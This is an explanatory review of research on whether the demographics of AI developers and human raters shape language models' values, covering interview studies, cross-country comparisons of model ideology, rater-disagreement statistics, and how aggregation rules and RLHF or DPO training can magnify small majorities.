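Professionals who build AI systems often believe that diversity helps them. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) draws on accounts from 25 such professionals, collected mostly through interviews, on four projects at one software company with operations in Brazil and Portugal. The projects were a sign-language translator, predictive models for an oil company, language models for education, and a facial-recognition system for a cosmetics firm.

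One interviewee said a deaf colleague's presence led the team to rethink how people would interact with the product. Another said that having someone from the deaf community on the project "completely changed the way we worked". A third described a team that revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo and other visible skin conditions, whom standard models had failed to represent. From these and similar accounts, the researchers derived six ways diversity helps teams deal with bias, including empathy with users and a wider range of perspectives on decisions.

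Self-reports like these can show how a colleague's background might lead to a different decision, and they include details that an outside researcher wouldn't think to measure. But they are not enough to establish how often this happens, or what the team would have done without that colleague. A demographically uniform team that had consulted deaf users might have made the same changes. The interviewees also didn't compare finished systems, so their accounts don't show that mixed teams' products were less biased.

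Nobody in the study reported conflict over diversity, although other research on software teams has found it. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given socially acceptable answers, because the interviews weren't anonymous and were about reducing bias, which few would openly oppose. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, by de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), lists uniform teams among six warning signs of bias. It appears to draw on the same 25 people and four projects, so it doesn't independently confirm the interview findings.

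### Models from different countries and companies

Another approach is to compare finished chatbots by who made them. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, using 19 language models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The paper has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

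The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, with a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they gave the same model its own description and asked how favourable the writer seemed towards that person, from very negative to very positive. They repeated this in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. They also labelled each person with the causes the person supported or opposed, such as free markets or the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each label.

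This method is closer to ordinary use than a political questionnaire is. But each model graded its own text, so two models could differ in their grading as well as in their descriptions.

Western models tended to rate people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups more favourably than other models did. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated many Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably.

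In the title of Buyl and colleagues' paper, "Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators," "creators" means companies and countries, although the title could suggest that developers pass their own beliefs on to their models. Buyl and colleagues didn't survey anyone who built the models, and they state that they did not aim to identify causes. When one of them, Tijl De Bie, told Dolan that the models' views match their creators', he meant the views that creators are "commonly perceived" to have.

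Comparing models from different countries can't isolate the effect of staff demographics, because other things differ too. A Chinese company probably employs more Chinese developers than an American one, but it is also likely to train on more Chinese text, hire raters who speak Chinese, sell to Chinese customers and follow Chinese law. Its managers may also have a policy on how the chatbot should treat political leaders. If all of these push the model in the same direction, researchers can't tell from the finished model how much each contributed. Replacing the whole staff with foreigners might change nothing if the law and the company's policy stayed the same.

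Comparing companies within one country removes some of these differences. Google's Gemini was considerably more favourable towards people associated with progressive causes than xAI's Grok, even though both companies are American and the researchers prompted both models in English. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. These companies probably recruit from much the same pool of engineers, so staff demographics don't look like a promising explanation, but nobody can rule them out without figures for the teams. Choices of data or instructions from management could produce the same pattern.

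Commercial incentives may explain a similar split in China. Baidu's model was more favourable towards people associated with central planning, and Alibaba's towards those associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs its model for the domestic market, while Alibaba may want to beat Western models on international leaderboards. If so, the models' leanings differ because the companies wanted different customers, even though the teams that built them were of similar nationality.

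Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, studied when national leanings appear during training. They compared the public base and chat versions of seven models by asking each which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, despite having trained mostly on Chinese text. The chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven models, the chat version had shifted from the base version in the direction one would expect from the developer's home region.

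This makes pretraining text a less likely source of such leanings, though a base model might have a leaning that forced choices don't bring out. The pattern across companies is also less tidy than six out of seven suggests. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. For the three Western models, the expected direction simply meant becoming less favourable to China, which is different from favouring one's own country. The chat model from the French company Mistral disfavoured France when the questions were in English and favoured it when they were in French. The same people had built it in both cases. (The English result is shaky, because the model rarely gave either of the two permitted answers.)

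Despite their paper's title, Bladon and Bent did not measure anything about the people who did the later training. That training combines the developers' choice of example answers, the company's rules and the raters' judgements, so a leaning that appears at this stage could come from any of them.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

A direct test has to link the demographics of particular developers to the behaviour of particular systems. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, did this for programs that classify Bengali text as positive or negative. They trained two existing language models on each of the 19 public datasets they found for the task, producing 38 classifiers. They also asked the datasets' creators about their gender, religion and nationality, and received answers for 12 of the 19 datasets.

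The researchers then ran the classifiers on sentences that differed only in the identity they expressed. For instance, Bengali speakers in Bangladesh and India commonly use different words for water. One classifier scored a sentence about water's importance to the environment 0.98 out of 1 for positivity with one word and 0.11 with the other.

Overall, 61% of the classifiers gave higher scores to sentences about men, and 24% to sentences about women. Muslim identities scored higher than Hindu ones in 61% of the classifiers and lower in 24%, and Bangladeshi identities scored higher than Indian ones in 50% and lower in 26%. Most of the developers were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi, so these totals alone are consistent with developers passing on a preference for people like themselves.

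But when Das and colleagues compared each classifier's bias with the background of the people who made its dataset, they found no statistically significant link. The choice of underlying language model did seem to matter, since classifiers built on the model trained specifically on Bengali were generally less biased than those built on the multilingual one. The test for demographics was weak, however, because it covered only 12 datasets, and so few of their makers were women, Hindus or Indians that even a real link would have been hard to detect. The study also measured how fairly classifiers score sentences about different groups, not what views a chatbot expresses on contested questions.

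No published study appears to have tested directly whether the demographics of a development team change the values a language model learns. Researchers could do this by recruiting many teams of different demographic makeup, giving them all the same base model and brief, and having each team choose the fine-tuning data and write the rater instructions. They could then compare the resulting models on questions like those that Bhatia and colleagues used. Fine-tuning a small model many times is affordable, but the researchers would probably need dozens of teams of each kind to separate the effect of demographics from ordinary differences between teams.

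## How far demographic groups disagree when they rate the same text

Raters are easier to study than development teams because researchers can show the same comment to a hundred people, record each person's age, gender and ethnicity, and compare the answers. Such studies test whether people from different groups judge the same output differently, which is the first of the four conditions for the makeup of a rater pool to matter. In most of them, people rate how offensive, hateful or unsafe a text is, not which of two answers about immigration is better. The studies are therefore better evidence about how models learn to handle insults and sensitive subjects than about how they acquire political leanings.

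### Three parts of a rating

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split each rating into three parts:

rating = baseline of the item + demographic deviation + individual remainder

The baseline in a rating is how a broad pool of people would judge the text on average. The demographic deviation is how far people who share the rater's demographic traits tend to differ from that average on this text. The remainder is everything else, including temperament, experience, mood and inconsistency, since a person may rate the same text differently on another day.

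Suppose 40% of a broad pool find a joke about pensioners offensive, but 55% of people over 60 do. Scoring "offensive" as 1 and "not offensive" as 0 gives a baseline of 0.40 and a deviation of +0.15 for the over-60s. A 70-year-old who takes offence gives a rating of 1, which leaves a remainder of 0.45. One who doesn't gives a 0, which leaves −0.55. Both remainders are at least three times as large as the deviation.

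Wang and colleagues used three public datasets to measure how much of the variation among ratings of the same item is associated with a single trait, such as age or gender. DICES contains chatbot conversations rated for safety. D3CODE contains online comments rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries, and POPQUORN contains Reddit comments, also rated for offensiveness. The largest share for any one trait was 6.2% in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES. The figure may be highest for D3CODE because only that dataset compares countries and world regions, but Wang and colleagues report only the maximum and do not name the trait behind it.

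Two people who rated the same item agreed 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. The rate differed by at most 3.1 percentage points between pairs from the same demographic group and pairs from different groups.

### Why a small share can hide a real gap

Demographics may matter more than these figures suggest, because a share of variation is a squared quantity, and squaring makes moderate differences look tiny.

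Take two groups of equal size whose average ratings differ by *d* standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures the spread of ratings within each group. Each group's average then lies *d*/2 from the overall average. The variance between the groups is the square of that distance, *d*²/4, and the variance within each group is 1. The share of the total variance that goes with group membership is therefore:

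share = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

If *d* is 0.5, a gap of half a standard deviation that most people would notice, group membership accounts for 0.0625 / 1.0625, or about 6%, of the variation. With yes-or-no ratings, it would account for about the same share if 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of the other called a comment offensive. A majority vote would then flag the comment in the first group but not in the second.

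The 2.6% in POPQUORN corresponds to a gap of about 0.33 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, and the 1.7% in DICES to a gap of about 0.26. These conversions are rough because most traits in the datasets have more than two groups, and the groups differ in size.

Differences in agreement also look smaller than the gaps between groups. When two equal groups give yes-or-no ratings, the difference between how often same-group pairs agree and how often mixed pairs agree equals the square of the gap between the groups. In the example above, the gap is 25 points, but same-group pairs agree 53% of the time and mixed pairs 47%, a difference of only 6 points. The largest difference that Wang and colleagues found, 3.1 points, therefore corresponds to a typical gap of about 18 points on a given item, and the gaps for most traits must be smaller.

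The more ratings somebody averages, the more such a gap matters. If the individual remainders are independent and have variance σ², the average of *n* of them has variance σ²/*n*, so the noise shrinks as *n* grows while the gap between the groups stays the same. With a gap of half a standard deviation, a random rater from the stricter group gives a higher rating than a random rater from the other group about 64% of the time. If we instead compare the averages of 25 raters from each group, the stricter group's is higher about 96% of the time. Training a model on many thousands of judgements is more like the second comparison, so a difference that nobody could see between two individuals might still show up in training.

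Wang and colleagues found something similar when they had language models predict ratings. Giving a model the rater's demographic details hardly improved its prediction of that person's rating. Average balanced accuracy was 58.7% without the details and at most 58.9% with them, while guessing would score 50%. Predictions of an item's average rating across all its raters improved much more, with squared error falling by about a third. They attribute this to individual noise averaging out.

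That explanation is mathematically sound but probably doesn't account for the whole improvement. In an average over the whole pool, the deviations of different groups largely cancel out, so a model can predict the average better without capturing how the groups differ. Wang and colleagues identified another cause. Without demographic details, the models predicted that 37% of the items would offend fewer than a tenth of people, when only 17% did. With the details, they predicted this for about 26% of the items. Mentioning a rater's background seems to have made the models predict less consensus, which helps whether or not they have any information about the group. When Wang and colleagues tested whether the models could predict which groups would depart from their usual pattern on which texts, the best result was less than 4 percentage points better than chance.

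### Thirteen thousand ratings from 262 people

Averaging removes individual noise only if enough different people gave the ratings, and even a large set of ratings may come from few people. POPQUORN's 13,036 offensiveness ratings came from 262 people, who gave about 50 each. Someone who takes offence easily will tend to give high ratings to most of their 50 comments. If that person is a 62-year-old woman, an analysis that treats her ratings as independent will count them as 50 pieces of evidence that women in their sixties take offence easily, although they all came from one woman.

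Pei and Jurgens, who collected the dataset, reported in 2023 that several traits, including age and race, affected how offensive people found the comments. Their analysis accounted for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some raters being stricter. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran the analysis and then added a personal baseline for each rater, after which none of the effects remained statistically significant.

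The estimates hardly changed between the first version and the second, but their standard errors, which measure how uncertain the estimates are, rose to about four times their original size. On the five-point scale, raters aged 30 to 34 gave scores 0.28 points lower than the comparison age group in both versions, while the standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.15. Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than the comparison group in the first version and 0.19 points higher in the second, while the standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16.

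The standard errors for all group differences grew about 3.6-fold. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, the 13,036 ratings contain about as much information on group differences as one rating each from 1,000 people would.

The new analysis leaves open whether the groups disagree. A gap of 0.28 points may be real, but 262 people across ten age groups are too few to establish it. The result counts against the earlier claim of firm evidence and is compatible with the modest gaps implied by Wang and colleagues' figures for the same dataset.

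Other studies may have the same weakness. *PluriHarms* (2026), which collected ratings of how harmful various prompts are, found that 10 of 13 demographic and psychological traits predicted the ratings. Male, liberal and more educated raters tended to give lower scores, and people who had seen more toxic material online tended to give higher ones. But the analysis used a separate baseline for each prompt and not for each rater, so some of the ten traits might not predict the ratings after the correction that Maurer and colleagues made. Together the traits explained 2.3% of the variation, which isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' shares because the total variation includes the large differences between mild and extreme prompts.

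### Gaps that depend on the text

A group may also be stricter than other groups about some texts and more lenient about others. These differences would partly cancel out in an average over a whole dataset. To look for such patterns, Maurer and colleagues analysed over 205,000 ratings from four datasets: POPQUORN, D3CODE, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and a collection of Reddit, Twitter and 4chan comments rated for toxicity.

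The researchers tested hundreds of effects at a time. Some involved only the rater, some only the text, and others a combination, such as whether older people react more strongly to hateful words. Testing so many effects usually produces false alarms, so the researchers used a method that shrinks estimates of small or uncertain effects towards zero. They kept an effect only if its 90% credible interval (the range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the model) excluded zero.

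In POPQUORN, 7 of 455 possible effects survived, and in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus 15 of 677 did. None of them was a demographic trait by itself. Most concerned only the wording of the text, such as how many words with negative sentiment it contained. Several of the others combined a trait with the wording:

- In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words made more difference to older people's ratings than to younger people's.
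- Also in POPQUORN, men and women differed in how their ratings changed when a comment named particular people, such as Trump.
- In D3CODE, women may have given higher ratings than men to comments containing slurs about prostitution.

The rating gap between two groups can also depend on another trait. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, older people gave lower ratings than younger people among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals. A study that compared only old and young raters could miss this. For example, if older conservatives rated half a point lower than younger conservatives, older liberals rated half a point higher than younger liberals, and all four groups were the same size, the average gap between old and young would be zero.

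Some of these patterns may come from how researchers assigned texts to raters. In the hate-speech corpus, Hindu raters appeared to react differently to texts full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues found that such texts happened to have gone to more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

A further test suggests that many of the specific patterns are unstable. The researchers randomly split D3CODE's raters into two equal sets with similar demographics and analysed each set separately. The comments and guidelines were the same, but only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both sets. For instance, Egyptian raters seemed to respond differently to abusive words in only one set, so someone who planned a rater pool around that difference might be relying on a chance result.

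The broader point is more believable than any single combination. If groups differ mainly on particular kinds of text, changing the makeup of the whole rater pool will have little effect on the ratings of most items. Maurer and colleagues suggest choosing raters for each item instead. For instance, many women of different backgrounds would rate comments with slurs aimed at women, while fewer people would rate texts that hardly anybody disputes.

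### What a model learns from a rater's demographics

If people in a group judge texts in a similar way, a model that has learned how some members judge should be better at predicting the ratings of others. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. The five rating tasks were to judge how intimate, offensive, polite, safe, or positive in sentiment a text was.

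The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict how a given person would answer. One version received only the text, and another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an arbitrary ID number for the rater, and a fourth received all of this information.

When the model predicted how raters in its training data would judge new texts, demographic details improved its predictions somewhat. Each rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID number brought no substantial further gain. For raters who were not in the training data, demographics barely improved predictions over the text alone.

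A real group pattern should carry over to new members of the group. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement did not, because nearly all of it came from raters with a combination of traits that nobody else in the test data shared. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would, and the model can learn her personal habits from it. For combinations that many raters shared, the researchers found no consistent or substantial gain.

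The experiment is good evidence against using demographics to simulate an individual's judgments, but weaker evidence against gaps between group averages. Knowing a trait that accounts for 6% of the variation in ratings reduces the typical error in predicting one person's rating by only about 3%. For a trait that accounts for 2%, the reduction is about 1%. Improvements this small are hard to detect, and some tasks had few raters for the model to learn from (104 for the safety ratings). The experiment did not test differences between countries, since all the raters lived in the United States.

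Orlikowski and colleagues' finding is therefore consistent with Wang and colleagues', because the average ratings of two large groups can differ even when knowing a person's group helps very little in predicting that person's next rating.

### Ethnicity, gender and age

To compare groups properly, researchers need similar numbers of people from each, all judging the same material. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *Whose View of Safety?* with DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images rather than text. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups of roughly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. At least 20 people rated each of 1,000 images, together with the prompt that produced it, on how harmful they found it themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it.

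The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group scores an image higher than a rater from the second, so 0.5 means no difference. The last column converts the probabilities for personal harm into standard deviations, assuming ratings follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Harmful to me | Harmful to others | Gap for "harmful to me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
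| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Gen Z (18–27) and Gen X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.01 |

Even the largest of these gaps would account for only about 1.5% of the variation in ratings if the two groups were the same size, which is close to the maximum that Wang and colleagues found for conversations with chatbots. Rastogi and colleagues also chose images because earlier raters had disagreed on them. The gaps would probably be smaller on a random selection, where most images are harmless.

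The gaps between ethnic groups and between genders roughly halved when people judged harm to others rather than to themselves. The groups may partly agree about what upsets people in general but differ in what upsets them personally. Developers therefore affect how far groups disagree when they choose the wording of the question.

The subject also affects how much groups disagree. The researchers simulated a typical safety check by repeatedly drawing five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that one side would usually flag as unsafe and the other would pass. Among the 450 images that concerned bias or stereotypes, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the rest would have passed, or about one in 17. Women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed in each of the three categories: bias, violence and sexual content.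 Age made no large difference for violent or sexual images, but Gen Z raters flagged more of the images involving bias.

Splitting raters into finer groups revealed somewhat larger differences. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within a group by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. The ratio was between 0.97 and 1.05 for groups defined only by gender or generation, 1.12 for Black raters, and almost 1.4 for Black Gen Z raters. But agreement across the whole pool was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so even a group with a ratio of 1.4 is far from unanimous.

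Age divided people least in that study but most in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), which introduced HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 chatbots by 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Participants chose a topic, talked to two anonymous models at once and picked the better one. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One of Mistral's models came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

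These shifts in rank make the groups' disagreement look larger than it is. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight difference in taste can move one of them several places. Participants also chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have preferred different models partly because they asked about different things. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells access to demographically varied samples.

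There is little evidence that values caused the differences. Most conversations (71.5%) were requests for information, and health and sport were the most common subjects. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when comparing the models on trust, ethics and safety, but 10% of the time when comparing them overall. Younger and older people may just like different writing styles. To find out whether they differ on moral questions, researchers would have to give them conversations in which the models take different moral positions.

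For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 participants to hold some conversations about their own values and others about something controversial in their community, and to rate the replies of 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Because participants wrote their own prompts, they did not all rate the same text, so a gap between two groups' average ratings could reflect what each group asked about.

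PRISM is more informative about which topics people raise. People with some traits were more likely to raise certain topics, although people of varied backgrounds raised every one of them. The type of conversation (about values, about controversy or unguided) also strongly affected the topic. So when raters write the prompts, a different pool of raters could change which topics the training data covers, even if everyone judged the answers alike.

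The traits that mattered most varied across the studies. Ethnicity and gender mattered more than age when people judged harmful images, and age mattered more than ethnicity or politics when they chose between chatbots. Groups differed most clearly on bias, where some of the raters belonged to the groups that the images stereotyped.

### Attitudes or demographics

Researchers often suspect that demographic traits matter mainly because they correlate with certain attitudes. If so, a company that wants a range of views would do better to ask raters about their attitudes than about demographic traits such as age.

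In both halves of D3CODE, Maurer and colleagues found that ratings varied with how much raters cared about protecting vulnerable people from harm, as measured by a questionnaire on moral intuitions. No other rater characteristic had an effect on its own in both halves. In the toxicity dataset, the effects that held in all three samples they analysed were whether a rater thought it was fine to see the comment and whether the rater wanted it removed. People who want a comment removed will tend to call it toxic, though, so the two answers may largely express one judgement.

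*Whose Values?* (2025) asked people which of 19 values, such as achievement or personal security, they saw in social media posts. For 8 of the 19, how strongly people held a value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post. There were also some partisan differences, with Republicans more likely to see humility or hedonism. Raters agreed little, with an average correlation of 0.20 between them. They were asked to recognise values, not to say whether they approved of them, so the results do not show that raters would reward a chatbot for sharing their values.

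Even a strong effect of attitudes would not make demographics irrelevant. Suppose that women on average care more about protecting the vulnerable, and that people who care more give higher ratings for offensiveness. An analysis that includes both gender and attitude will give the credit to attitude, and gender may seem to have no effect. Recruiting more women would still raise the average rating, because they would bring the attitude with them. To predict what a change in the makeup of a pool will do, a developer needs the whole difference between the groups, not what remains after adjusting for attitudes. (This doesn't explain why the effects in POPQUORN disappeared, since that reanalysis covered only gender, race, age and education.)

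Some evidence points in the other direction. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, studied a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They trained models to predict individual commenters' verdicts from what those commenters had written about themselves elsewhere on the forum. On a 100-point measure of accuracy that weights both verdicts equally, a model with no personal information scored 56.0. Statements of attitude raised the score to 57.4, and demographic statements raised it to 58.6.

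The lead for demographics is slim, and the researchers sorted the statements crudely, using word patterns. Their "demographic" statements included being happily married, and the pattern for attitudes also caught remarks such as "I think that's a good plan". The model did better than with either kind of statement, scoring 62.6, when it simply received five comments that the same person had made about similar conflicts, whatever they contained.

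## How a mixed pool of ratings becomes one training signal

A gap between two groups' ratings affects a model only if it remains after the *aggregation rule* combines several raters' judgements into one training signal. Choosing this rule means choosing whose views count, though developers may not think of it that way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a developer who pools the labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors has adopted an aggregation rule without stating it. The effect of recruiting more raters from one group depends heavily on the rule.

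### Averages, votes and unanimous labels

An average responds smoothly to the mix of raters. Suppose group A gives an answer 3.8 out of 5 on average and group B gives it 3.2. A pool that is 60% A averages 3.56, and a pool that is 80% A averages 3.68. In general:

change in the average = change in A's share × group gap

The average moves by the share of the pool that shifts multiplied by the gap between the groups, which here is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Both factors have to be fairly large for the average to move much. In the image study by Rastogi and colleagues, the gap between Black and White raters was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so shifting 20% of a pool from one group to the other would move the average by about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

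Under a majority vote, by contrast, changing the mix of raters changes the label only if it changes which side wins. If 70% of group A and 40% of group B call a comment offensive, the label is "offensive" whether A makes up 60% or 80% of the pool. It flips only when A's share falls below a third, and near that point a handful of raters can change it. A vote of 51% to 49% also produces the same label as a unanimous one, so the training data contains no record of the losing votes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research on labelled datasets in which majority voting under-represented some demographic groups.

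Some developers keep only the items on which all raters agree, which can discard a lot of data. When opinion is evenly split, three randomly chosen raters agree a quarter of the time and five agree about 6% of the time. The discarded items are also the contested ones, where a different pool would have been most likely to give a different answer.

The last option is to keep every rating as a separate training example. With enough data, the model then learns what share of raters chose each answer, and this share changes with the mix of raters, just as an average does. Developers who also record which rater gave each rating can later change how they combine the ratings, which they couldn't do if they had stored only majority labels.

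### How training magnifies a small majority

Most reward models use the formula from the first section that links score differences to choices, known as the *Bradley-Terry model*. It also works in reverse. If a share *p* of raters prefers answer X to answer Y, the score difference that fits their choices best is:

score difference = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This is 0 when raters are evenly split, 0.20 when 55% prefer X and 0.41 when 60% do. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of the higher-scoring answer, held back by the penalty β for straying from the fine-tuned model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a known solution for where this process ends up:

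final odds of X = starting odds of X × exp(score difference / β)

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives X and Y equally often and β is 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies the score difference by ten, which raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. If 50% of raters prefer X, the trained model gives X 50% of the time. If 55% prefer X, it gives X about 88% of the time, and if 60% do, about 98%. At β = 1, the model would match the raters' split. With no penalty, the model would give X every time even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

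Now suppose group A prefers X 55% of the time and group B prefers it 45% of the time. If A makes up 60% of the raters, the overall preference for X is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 51%, and the model gives X about 60% of the time. If A makes up 80%, the overall preference rises by only two percentage points, to 53%, but the model gives X about 77% of the time, up about 17 points.

The rule for combining ratings can matter as much as the mix of raters. The table applies four such rules to many pairs of answers like this one, with the same group preferences for every pair.

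| Rule | Labels for X, A at 60% | Labels for X, A at 80% | Model gives X, A at 60% | Model gives X, A at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 51.0% | 53.0% | 60% | 77% |
| Majority of three random raters | 51.5% | 54.5% | 65% | 86% |
| Only pairs on which three random raters agree | 53.0% | 58.9% | 77% | 97% |
| Majority of the whole pool | 100% | 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Keeping only unanimous labels from the original pool moves the model to 77%, the same result as keeping every rating and raising A's share from 60% to 80%. A developer could therefore change a model's leaning on this question without replacing any raters.

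These figures assume that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, which takes a great many judgements. In a sample of 1,000, the share preferring X would typically be off by about 1.6 points through chance alone, nearly as much as the two-point shift from changing the mix. The figures also assume that both groups judge the same kinds of pairs, that there are only two possible answers, and that training runs until it reaches the best trade-off between score and penalty. Real runs may fall far short of that trade-off, as Bhatia and colleagues' reinforcement learning on one-sided immigration labels did.

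Equal starting odds are also unusual. If the fine-tuned model gives X only 10% of the time, raising A's share from 60% to 80% moves the result from 14% to 27%. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model's probability of producing one rather than the other was usually close to 0 or 1, perhaps because the answers differed in length. Multiplying very small odds by a modest number leaves them small. The example shows that a slight difference between groups can become a large difference in a model, but not how often this happens.

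### When a third answer decides which group wins

With only two answers, the one more raters choose gets the higher score, but this is not guaranteed with three or more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model as input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

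*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the difference with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. If a colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first.

This affects how many raters a group needs for its favourite to win. If red and blue are the only options, the blue camp wins once it has more than half the raters. If green is added, the blue camp needs more than two thirds, even though green is nobody's favourite, because the red camp ranks green above blue and blue loses points as a result.

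The threshold also depends on how often developers include each answer in the comparisons. It is 50% plus half of green's share of the sampled answers, so if half of those answers are green, the blue camp needs more than three quarters of the raters. Two companies with identical rater pools could therefore get different winners because their models generated different answers for the raters to compare.

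*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that DPO has the same property. In one of its examples, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is best. Raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data. In another, one group strongly wants long summaries, a second strongly wants short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO favours medium-length summaries, although long and short ones would each satisfy people more on average.

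They also found the pattern in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, even though it was only the second or third choice of each group (Republicans, Democrats and everyone else). Averaging the groups' estimated preferences favoured "not at all likely". These estimates come from a model of how people choose, so they are less reliable than the survey responses.

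Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average satisfaction when raters' disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. That condition fails when a group objects to one particular kind of answer, as people might if it insults them. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), later work found that pooled training follows pairwise majorities, rather than Borda count, if a single person labels each comparison.

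Developers can also switch to another voting rule by changing the formula that training minimises. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) built formulas for two such rules in *Differential Voting*. Copeland's rule counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins, and Kemeny's picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. Blue would win the five-person vote under either rule.

### Strong preferences that comparisons do not record

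Because weak and strong preferences count the same in training, a majority with a slight preference can outvote a minority that cares a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the company trains it on users' choices, the chatbot will mention the grants less often.

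Suppose 80% of users are well-off and lose one point of satisfaction from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain ten points. Mentioning the grants raises average satisfaction by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but the response that mentions them still loses 80% of the comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They assume that each person has a *utility* between 0 and 1 for each answer, which measures how much the person values it. People tend to choose the answer they value more, but with some randomness. A number, here called *k*, describes how closely their choices follow their utilities. At *k* = 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one more than 99% of the time. A method's *distortion* is then:

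distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves, in the worst case

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*k* / 2) × (1 + e^−*k*) / (1 − e^−*k*)

which is about 2.5 at *k* = 5.

The proof uses a small minority with intense preferences. Suppose 20% of people value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At *k* = 5, members of the minority choose X nearly every time, and members of the majority, who care little either way, choose it about 38% of the time, so X wins about half of its comparisons. Its average utility is 0.20, two and a half times the 0.08 of every other answer. But the records look exactly as they would if nobody had any preference, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

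Some methods come closer to the limit than others. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a model to produce a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the best possible guarantee. For the usual reward-model method and for DPO, the worst case is at least about twice as bad as with Nash learning when *k* is large, even with no penalty for differing from the fine-tuned model. With the penalty, the worst case can grow exponentially in *k*.

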